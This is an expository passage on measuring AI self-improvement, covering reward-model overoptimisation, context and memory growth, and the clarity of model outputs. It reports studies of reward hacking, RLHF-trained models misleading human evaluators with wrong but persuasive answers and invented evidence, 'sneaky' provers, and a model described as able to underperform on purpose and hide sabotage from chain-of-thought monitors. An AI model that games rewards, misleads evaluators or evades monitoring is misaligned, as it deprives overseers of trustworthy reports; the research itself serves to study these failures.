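Leo Gao and colleagues measured how far one can optimise a proxy before performance on the target declines. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model, a language model trained to score answers, to supply the "gold" score instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest.

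The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept going up. With R as the gain in gold score, the curves were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the error levels above. The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original ones. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The team fitted this curve on values of n up to 1,000 and confirmed it at 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak.

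One possible explanation for the fall is noise with occasional huge errors. Normally distributed noise can't explain it, because a higher proxy score would then always mean a higher expected gold score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the proxy and the target are negatively correlated among the top scores. A timing script that reports zero seconds whenever a program crashes would produce such errors, and a long enough search will find a program that crashes.

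The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 series models, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. These experiments used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the achievable gain depends on the data behind the proxy. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that

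gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true reward, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons the proxy learned from, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. More data raises it very slowly: if the gain is proportional to √ln M, 500 times as many comparisons buy about 40% more.

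They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a model in place of human raters, here a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For their smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and ln M explained 99.0%, so the data show that the growth is slow but do not establish its exact form.

These experiments optimise against a proxy once, whereas a self-improving system does so in every round. Picking the best of 100 answers gives a KL divergence of 3.6. Ten such rounds, each starting from the last winner, can add up to 36, while picking the best of 60,000 answers once gives 10. These figures are only a rough guide, because Leo Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation. They do suggest that a loop can reach the falling part of the curve through a series of small steps.

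### When optimised proxies work

Much of machine learning optimises proxies, and it has produced systems that work. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that reward hacking has "usually been avoidable in practice", given some care. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five of them but not in the other four.

The theory is compatible with this record, because a hackable proxy is only one that *could* mislead, and the measured curves rise before they fall. A proxy tends to work when real differences between candidates are large compared with the noise, when the winners still resemble the cases on which someone checked the proxy, and when optimisation stops early enough. It also helps if the proxy is nearly the target itself. For example, a firm that only sorts lists of 1,000 items can judge a program by its speed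 on such lists, even if the program is slow on a million. Finally, the agent that proposes changes must be unable to raise the score except by doing the task better, which is hard to guarantee for a capable coding agent.

Wu and colleagues' trial on real data, using an image classifier, met most of these conditions. In each round, the system trained three copies of the current model with different learning rates and picked the one that was most accurate on development images. The first winner beat its parent by 11.7 points on those images, 11.9 points in the confirmation test, and 12.0 points on held-out images that played no part in any decision. The second winner led its parent by 0.43 points on the development images and 0.04 on the held-out images, but it trailed by 0.02 in the confirmation test, and the system kept the old version.

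## Growth of the context and of stored memory

Counting tokens costs almost nothing, which makes growth of the context an attractive proxy for improvement. The hobbyist's project with the growing prompt used it as half of its measure. But "growth of the context" can refer to any of four quantities:

- The *context window* is the longest input a model accepts. The model's developer sets it, so a system that edits only its scaffold cannot enlarge it.
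- The *input received* is what the scaffold sends to the model for one answer. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists its usual parts, which include instructions, examples, descriptions of tools, retrieved documents, memory and earlier turns of the conversation.
- The *input used* is the part that helps the model answer. It doesn't appear in any log, so finding it takes experiments.
- The *stored memory*, kept between runs, can be much larger than any single input, because a scaffold may retrieve only a few notes at a time.

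Stored memory can double without increasing the input a model receives, if the scaffold still retrieves ten notes per task. A model can also use much less of the input than it receives. In *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long inputs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for retrieving facts fell from 84.96 to 49.67 as the test range increased from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. Its score for learning from examples in the input was still 98.32, so how much of an input a model can use depends on the task.

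### Why growth might be a good sign

Ren and colleagues describe self-improving agents as systems that convert experience into accumulated gains in capability. If a coding agent spends an hour on Monday finding out how to run a project's tests, it shouldn't have to find out again on Tuesday. A language model with fixed weights can use this information later only if it is in the input, so a system that learns from experience will normally have more and more to put there.

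This becomes an argument for counting tokens if the added notes are correct and relevant at least some of the time and the model can ignore the rest without performing worse. Extra text can't harm an ideal reasoner that is free to ignore it. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come close to claiming the same of language models. They argue that people often benefit from concise generalisations, whereas language models do better with long, detailed contexts from which they pick out what matters.

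### A proof of unbounded growth

The "Noise-to-Meaning" model, which Ando (2025), in *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data*, presents as a minimal theory of recursive self-improvement, goes further. A system with context C turns a random input n, drawn on the basis of its own earlier outputs, into an output Ψ(n, C). An update rule U then writes this output into the context:

C(t+1) = U(C(t), Ψ(n(t), C(t)))

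Let ‖C‖ be the size of the context and Ω(m) the amount of information in an output m. The main theorem has two conditions:

1. There is a threshold Γ such that Ω(m) > Γ whenever ‖C‖ > Γ. Once the context is large enough, every output is informative.
2. Each update enlarges the context by at least a fixed fraction of that information: ‖C(t+1)‖ ≥ ‖C(t)‖ + δΩ(m), with δ > 0.

Once the context has passed the threshold, it grows by at least δΓ in every step, and therefore without limit. Ando also assumes that different random inputs lead to different outputs, which prevents the loop from settling on a fixed context.

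The growing quantity is the size of the context. Nothing in the model refers to tasks, so the theorem doesn't show that capability grows, and its second condition already assumes most of the conclusion. One of the measures that Ando suggests for Ω makes this plain. It is the number of bits that a compression program saves on the output, and compression saves most on repetitive text. A program that adds one random digit and a thousand blank spaces to its context in every step therefore meets all the conditions, though it can do nothing else. (There is also an error in the treatment of this measure. A lemma claims that compression saves at least one bit on every non-empty message, but no lossless method can shorten every message.)

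Ando also ran a small language model, Llama-3-8B, on its own output for ten rounds. When the model chose its words with some randomness, the context grew by about 22 tokens a round and reached 218. When it always chose the most likely word, growth stopped at 9 tokens. The model had no task to perform, so the experiment can't show whether the longer context was useful. Ando proves that a fixed context window also ends the unbounded growth. The context then fills the window, loses its oldest text and fills up again.

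### A playbook of notes, and its collapse

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence for growth, because they measured performance on tasks. Their method, agentic context engineering (ACE), builds up a "playbook" of short notes in four steps:

1. A *Generator* attempts a task and marks which existing notes helped or misled it.
2. A *Reflector* studies the record of the attempt and extracts lessons.
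3. A *Curator* turns these lessons into a few new entries.
4. An ordinary program merges the entries into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it helped or did harm, and a further step removes entries that mean nearly the same thing.

The same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played all three roles, so the notes could not contain knowledge from a stronger model. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications such as email and file storage, the average score rose from 42.4% without the playbook to 59.4% with it. The score still reached 57.2% when the Reflector wasn't given the correct answers, because it got some feedback from whether the agent's code ran or failed. A rival method that favours short prompts reached 46.4%, but the two methods also wrote different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

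The small, separate updates are meant to prevent what Zhang and colleagues call *context collapse*. They observed it in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a language model rewrites all the notes at every step. By step 60 of a run on AppWorld, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%.

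This case supports counting tokens less strongly than it appears to, because accuracy without any notes was 63.7%. The 18,282 tokens of notes had added only 3 points, and the 122 tokens that replaced them left accuracy 6.6 points lower than with no notes. The loss of detail can explain a fall back to 63.7%, but the rest of the fall must have come from something in the short version or, since this is a single case, from chance.

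Growth didn't always help ACE either. On a test of labelling items in financial documents, the base model scored 70.7%. When ACE added notes during the test without seeing any correct answers, the score fell to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues explain that misleading signals can pollute the notes when there is no reliable feedback. The token count presumably rose in these runs, as it did in the successful ones. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that some tasks need only brief instructions, and that a single reusable rule may be enough for certain games.

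### The cost of longer input

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can ignore useless text without losing accuracy. They took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and put the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. They separately asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than with the short input.

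Accuracy also fell in many cases when the filler was only blank spaces, though the effect varied widely. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and none on adding up variables. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, while Gemini gained 6.2 on mathematics.

Newer models still show the effect. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that adding a few hundred tokens of distracting text can shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and that longer additions can shorten it by 50%. Accuracy fell mainly on problems of medium or high difficulty, so a test with only easy problems could miss the decline. *General Decision Models* (2026) finds that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 become less accurate as inputs grow from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and that they make the least use of evidence in the middle of the input. That experiment doesn't separate the effect of input length from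 the difficulty of finding the evidence.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) seriously challenges the view that input length itself reduces accuracy. Liu hid a statement giving, for example, the secret code of a river in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. With neutral filler, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96% of the time. When the filler consisted of similar statements about rivers and other things, its accuracy on the longer inputs fell to between 11% and 21%.

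Contradictory statements caused almost all of the loss of accuracy. In tests of five small models on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% when no other statement gave the river a different code, and between 25% and 52% when one or more did. Apparently nothing in the input showed which code was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. The result is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the models, but it is directly relevant to stored memory. A system that records one test command in March and a different one in June, and keeps both notes without dates, creates the same problem for itself.

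Liu also criticises an experiment in which Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model but kept the distance between facts and question. In Liu's retrieval task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered the score by 46 points, while leaving it visible didn't lower the score at all. Hiding the text leaves a long gap of a kind that doesn't occur in training, so this method can't measure how much length lowers performance. Blank spaces may also be a poor substitute for ordinary text. On general-knowledge questions, 4,096 tokens of spaces lowered a small model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

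Neutral text seems to do little harm when a model only has to find a fact, at least for the small models that Liu tested. It does more harm when the model has to reason about a hard problem. In a self-improving system, the notes most likely to do harm are those that contradict each other, and their number can grow as the memory gets older.

### Instruction files and self-written skills

The simplest stored memory is a text file that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. Such files, often called AGENTS.md, describe a code repository and its commands and conventions. *Agent READMEs* (2025) calls them a persistent long-term memory for the agent. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. Several companies advise developers to let the agent write the file.

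Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents. They used 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of repairs to popular software that has no such files. Four agents attempted each task without a file and with a file written by a language model. The agents also tried the 138 new tasks with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the changed code passed all the tests.

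Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and by 2% on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Chance could explain all three differences. Even for the developers' files, a difference at least this large would have a 21% probability if the files had no effect. Model-written files did raise the cost, by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks.

The instruction files did affect the agents' behavior. Agents used a certain Python tool 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But descriptions of the repository didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner, and the length of the instruction file had no significant effect on success. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that the models probably know Python's tools well, so instruction files may be more useful for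 less common languages.

The evidence on these files is unsettled. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists this trial and a second one, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), under "null or conflicting" results. The paper on the second trial cites earlier work in which the files saved time and tokens.

Effects are larger for *skills*, which are folders of instructions, and sometimes scripts and examples, for a type of task. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had written or selected. These skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, which fits the weak results for instruction files. The average gain probably overstates what a typical skill adds, because the team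 rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

For three of the combinations, the agent also had to write its own skills before it started on the task. *Skill∞* (2026) repeats the comparison with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, shown in the last row:

| Model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
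| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% |

All four models did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues examined the records of the first three and found several causes. Some agents never discovered the skills they had written, some spent effort writing skills when they needed it for the task, and some followed confidently worded instructions that were wrong. The size of the loss is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports figures from an earlier version of the benchmark in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average.

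These agents wrote their skills before they had any results to learn from, so the trials don't rule out that systems can learn from experience. *Skill∞* describes a method for optimising skills automatically. GPT-6 Luna reached 60.7% with this method, more than with the human-curated skills, and 55.9% with a version that lacked the self-improvement stage. So a system can add material to its own memory that makes it better or worse, and either kind increases the token count.

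### When a smaller memory works better

Making the context smaller can improve a system. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which a model builds web pages over a long conversation, finds that reducing the context window, even to 10,000 tokens, can improve Claude 4 Sonnet's results. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that four leading models gave up on long search tasks or offered uncertain wrong answers long before their windows were full. Methods that lowered the peak context length kept them searching. Li and colleagues found that, among human-curated skills, focused ones with at most three modules worked better than large bundles.

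A system might delete outdated notes, shrinking its memory from 15,000 tokens to 6,000 and raising its success rate from 60% to 65%. If improvement is measured by memory growth, this edit counts as a decline, and a loop that selects for growth would reverse it.

A shrinking context is no more reliable as a measure of improvement, because the effect of a deletion depends on what it removes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares agents whose context was left alone, compressed or padded, on tasks of increasing length. Success fell as the number of steps rose in every condition, and compression made the fall steeper. The reported trends imply that doubling the number of steps would lower a 50% success rate to about 39% with the context left alone and 33% with compression. Context collapse is an extreme example of the harm compression can do.

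### Removing the memory

A system can raise its token count without learning anything by storing the same fact in several wordings, padding its notes with headings and summaries, or keeping notes that no longer apply. Removing duplicates, as ACE does, prevents the most obvious inflation but doesn't remove notes that are unique and useless.

A better measure of the same idea is how much success depends on the memory. Li and colleagues use this design for skills and suggest it for memory stores as well. The same system attempts the same tasks with and without its memory, and

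memory gain = success rate with the memory − success rate without it

Dividing this by the number of tokens added gives the gain per token. By this measure, the 18,282 tokens in Dynamic Cheatsheet added about 0.16 points per thousand. The calculation is most useful for comparing successive additions. Suppose a system solves 50% of tasks with no memory, 60% with 5,000 tokens and 62% with 15,000. The first 5,000 tokens added 2 points per thousand, and the next 10,000 added 0.2.

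A third condition can separate the benefit of the notes' content from the harm of their length. Liu recommends that any claim about length include a control with visible neutral text. If the system in the example scored 47% with 15,000 tokens of neutral text, the length would lower the score by 3 points and the content would raise it by 15, for a net gain of 12.

The ratio shouldn't be used alone, because it favours tiny memories. A note of 100 tokens that adds 1 point has a far better ratio than a playbook of 15,000 tokens that adds 12, but most users would prefer the playbook. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the provider's cache supplied 91.8% of the input tokens, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. The instruction files that Gloaguen and colleagues took from developers averaged 641 words, yet they increased costs by up to 19%, largely because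 agents did more work after reading them. The total cost per solved task includes the effects of both caching and this extra work.

The tasks must be held out, because otherwise stored answers would produce a large gain. Li and colleagues rejected skills that contained expected outputs, task-specific file names, or commands copied from the reference solution. A self-improving system needs a similar check on the notes it writes for itself.

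Removing notes one at a time can also misjudge their usefulness. If two notes contain the same essential fact, removing either changes nothing, so both seem useless. The system can also inflate the result by moving instructions from its prompt into its memory. It then fails without the memory, so the measured gain from memory is large even though the complete system is no better than before. Running the seed system on the same tasks reveals this, because its score will match that of the new version with its memory.

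## Clarity of the output

The hobbyist who counted tokens also required the system to keep its "clarity of thought". In practice, checking this meant reading what the model wrote. People easily confuse clarity with fluency, coherence, persuasiveness or correctness, and a system can gain one of these while losing another.

### Clear, fluent, coherent, persuasive or correct

An example in *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates most of these qualities. GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about 4-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. After two revisions, its translation was "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". This sentence is fluent but barely coherent. It is unclear because a reader can't tell whether the rats are ill, and it is wrong on either reading. It still persuaded GPT-4, which gave it a perfect score,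 while a human rater took off 11 points out of 25.

| Quality | Meaning | A common way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The sentences are grammatical and read naturally | A model trained to rate text |
| Coherence | The parts fit together without contradiction | A person or judge model looks for gaps and conflicts |
| Clarity | Readers can follow the text well enough to find its errors | Readers' accuracy and speed in checking it |
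| Persuasiveness | Readers believe the text | The share of wrong answers that readers accept |
| Correctness | The answer is right | Known answers or test programs |

The table's definition of clarity follows Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), who call it legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a worked solution to a school mathematics problem was valid, and recorded their accuracy and speed. This tests what readers understood instead of asking for their impression, but the result depends on who the readers are and how long they have, as well as on the text.

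Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, note that some researchers ask whether a person can follow the text, while others have a judge model look for meaningless passages. Their own measure gives a weaker model the first 2% of a stronger model's written reasoning, then the first 4% and so on, and has it try to finish the problem each time. The reasoning scores highly if the weaker model's average success rate across all these starting points is high.

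### Why clarity is worth watching

Incoherent text can be an early sign that a loop is breaking down, and it is easy to notice. The hobbyist had no test suite, but could tell from the logs when the system's output was becoming incoherent and step in.

Kirchner and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length. Contractors had already become slower and less accurate at checking solutions from before the drop, so someone who tracked only accuracy would have noticed the problem later. This was a single experiment, and a higher length limit might have postponed the drop.

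Clarity also matters because readers can check only work they can follow. A reviewer can spot reward hacking in readable code but may miss it in convoluted code. Kirchner and colleagues compare this to courts, which publish written opinions so that others can examine their decisions. On this view, clarity makes other evidence of improvement easier to trust, even if it isn't itself evidence of improvement.

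### Polishing without improving

A loop can keep revising text long after the revisions stop helping. In *The allure of iterative improvement loops (AI experiments)*, Johnson (2025), a technical writer, describes asking Google's Gemini to consider how to improve one of his blog posts, make the changes, and repeat this ten times. He thought the second and third drafts were the best. In rounds 7 to 10 the model mostly swapped one word for another, and the final version was so awkward and pretentious that he went back to his original.

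The loop had no step for rejecting a draft, so each round built on the previous draft whether or not that draft was an improvement. The evidence is one essay, judged by its author, who may simply prefer his own style.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, ran a more controlled version with a newer model. GPT-5.5 revised the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each, under instructions to improve the writing and preserve all the technical content. With the model's randomness at its usual setting, the average size of an edit followed the curve

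Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where Δₜ is roughly the share of characters that changed in round t, counting from zero. Apart from a floor of 0.7%, each edit was about 40% as large as the one before. With the randomness turned down to zero, the abstracts stopped changing altogether after an average of 2.6 rounds.

A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared three versions of ten of these abstracts. Its average clarity score rose from 4.0 for the original to 4.7 after one revision and 5.0 after ten, and it preferred the last version every time. Technical fidelity scored 5.0 throughout. The loop seems to have improved the writing, but it did not change GPT-5.5's capabilities or the research the abstracts described. Using clarity to measure self-improvement would still have shown a one-point gain, with no room to show more because 5.0 is the top of the scale.

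It is hard to say why this loop ended well and Johnson's ended badly. This one had narrower instructions, a newer model, and a model instead of a person as the judge. Judge models are biased toward certain lengths and styles.

The older experiments by Xu and colleagues compared what models thought of their own revisions with an outside measure of quality. Each model scored its output, revised it, and kept the revision only if its own score went up. They then calculated the model's *self-bias*:

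self-bias = average of (the model's score − the true score)

Ten rounds made the English translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini more fluent and easier to understand, according to a separate model trained to rate text. But the translations didn't get closer to the reference translations, and a human rater found no measurable gain. GPT-4 and Gemini also increasingly overrated their own Yoruba translations. Their self-bias, measured against the human ratings, rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini on a 25-point scale.

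Models may overrate their own text partly because its wording is familiar. In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues had the three models rewrite another system's translations in their own style. The translations got worse, but the models overrated them more than before.

Self-refinement still helped on some tasks. When GPT-3.5 had to fit about 30 given words into a text, the share of its texts that included all of them rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, although its own evaluations indicated a much larger gain. Translations also improved when the feedback came from a program with access to the reference translation. In the Llama 2 family, the largest model's self-bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the smaller models' self-bias kept growing. Current models may therefore judge their own work more accurately than those of 2024 did. Wu and colleagues' results don't show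 whether this is so, because GPT-5.5 did not score its own revisions.

### Wrong answers that convince people

The problem remains when a human replaces the model as evaluator. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to imitate people's ratings and the language model then learns to write what the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model better at its task or only better at winning approval.

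They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using two different reward models in separate runs. They trained a second model to write programs. Because no large set of human ratings existed for the programs, they rewarded this model when a program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. The first two columns of figures below count only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

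| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All judgments in error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14.3 points, but correctness barely rose. The evaluators put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model and writing slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the model got better at the task and misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward appears to have caused the problem.

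On the questions, training for approval made a model's wrong arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Before training, a model might begin by defending answer A and end up defending answer B, and evaluators noticed. Training partly removed this incoherence, which had been a useful warning that the answer was wrong.

On programming tasks, the trained model became more persuasive while its code became less clear. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on a few tests of their own. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find. Human approval can therefore rise whether the output becomes more or less clear, even if the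 answers don't improve.

### Right answers that are hard to follow

A system's output can also become less clear as the system becomes more capable. OpenAI's summary *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that when Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only for correct answers, contractors with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions.

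The same question arises for *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) covers 14 models. Three of them (R1, R1-Zero and QwQ) often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning but then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible.

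One explanation is that the training rewards the final answer, so the words before it only need to help produce it. Quanta Magazine quotes the computer scientist William Merrill as saying that nothing guarantees a chain of thought is meaningful. The experiments leave open whether the illegible text helps the model. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that accuracy fell heavily when a model received only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests that it was using the rest. But when a model attempted the same question many times, the illegibility of an attempt had no real correlation with how well it did. Illegible reasoning may therefore be useful to a model without being any better than legible reasoning.

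The size of the effect is also in doubt. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the experiments with R1 on science questions, using the same code but a different company to run the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. Some of R1's odd text may therefore have come from how the first company ran the model. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* experiments with smaller models derived from R1 and still finds that several training set-ups led to high accuracy alongside nonsensical text, especially those that made the choice of words more random.

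Roytburg and colleagues compared capability and clarity across 12 openly available reasoning models, using about 84,000 chains of thought. They tested the weaker readers only on problems that all the stronger models had solved. Five of the models show how much depends on the definition of clarity (rank 1 is best):

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for usefulness to weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
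| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

The most accurate model was nearly the least useful to weaker readers. Across all models, accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39, but Kimi-K2-Thinking did well on both, so capable models don't have to be hard to follow. Brevity is a particularly poor measure of clarity, since the least accurate model wrote the shortest reasoning and the two models most useful to weaker readers were among the wordiest.

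Readable reasoning can also leave out what the reader needs to know. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's *monitorability* is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, meaning that its chain of thought is less useful for detecting bad behavior. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

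OpenAI does not say that Astra's reasoning is harder to read. It found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. Even so, a loop that checked only whether the reasoning was clear could miss this kind of change. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more worried about Astra's design, which uses *looped Transformers*, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

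### What legibility costs

If training for correctness alone makes solutions harder to follow, one can train for legibility as well. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with a *prover–verifier game*, which has three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A much larger model, the prover, practises two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
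3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

The contractors took no part in this training, yet with each round they became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the starting model's and far more often correct. But the game achieved only about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%. This loss is known as the *legibility tax*. A loop that required clear solutions would have rejected the version that solved 80% of the problems. That could be the right choice for a user who has to check every answer, but it shows that clarity and accuracy can conflict.

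The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked with verifiers about a thousand times smaller than the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller, and the solutions were accurate but hard to follow when it was as large as the prover.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by training a solver only for correctness and a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answers. The translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer unusually convincing. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game.

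This is promising but preliminary. The models were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suspect that the original game did so badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. A translation helps a reader check the answer but doesn't show how the solver reached it, so it wouldn't solve the problem OpenAI reports with Astra.

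### Longer input, equally clear output

The hobbyist's measure combines clarity with growth. A new version counts as better if

input length (new) > input length (old), and clarity (new) ≥ clarity (old)

The second condition is meant to stop the system from filling its prompt with junk, but it excludes only junk that confuses the model. The system can still pad its notes with headings and summaries, as long as the replies stay as clear as before.

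A system can also pass this test because its base model is stronger. If the builder replaces the language model with a newer one that stays coherent at 40,000 tokens, the input can grow from 15,000 to 40,000 tokens with no loss of clarity. The whole system may well be more capable, but the model's developer made that improvement. Running the old scaffold with the new model would show how much of the gain the system itself contributed.

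Better summarising, however, fails the test because it shortens the input. Like growth alone, it does not count as improvement under this measure, even if the replies become clearer and cheaper.

The clarity condition also gets weaker as language models improve. When nearly every version writes prose clear enough to meet it, the measure comes close to counting tokens.

On a more generous reading, the hobbyist may have wanted to know how much information the system could handle coherently at once. That is a real ability, and one could test it by placing facts in different sections of the prompt, asking questions that require combining them, and finding the longest prompt at which the answers are still right. The result would then depend on correct answers rather than on clear prose alone.

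A clarity check can warn of a breakdown. Suppose one change in ten damages the system, and a reader notices a loss of clarity after 60% of the damaging changes and 5% of the others. If the reader notices a loss, there is a 57% chance that the change did damage, which is high enough to justify investigating. If the reader notices nothing, the chance of damage falls from 10% to about 4.5%, but this gives no reason to think that the change helped.

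For such a check, the old and new versions should answer the same questions, and the reader shouldn't know which version wrote which reply. The reader should also see the reasoning where possible, since R1's final answers looked normal even when its reasoning didn't.

The check works best if the loop doesn't use it to choose changes. Kirchner and colleagues tested their verifiers by rewarding provers only for being convincing, and counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to this attack until the fourth round of training.

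## Scores given by a model, including the system itself

A person can check a few drafts a day, but a self-improvement loop may produce a hundred versions overnight. Test programs are fast enough, but they work only when a result is either right or wrong, such as whether code runs or an equation is solved correctly. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a legal summary is fair or an essay is moving, so builders usually use a judge model for such tasks.

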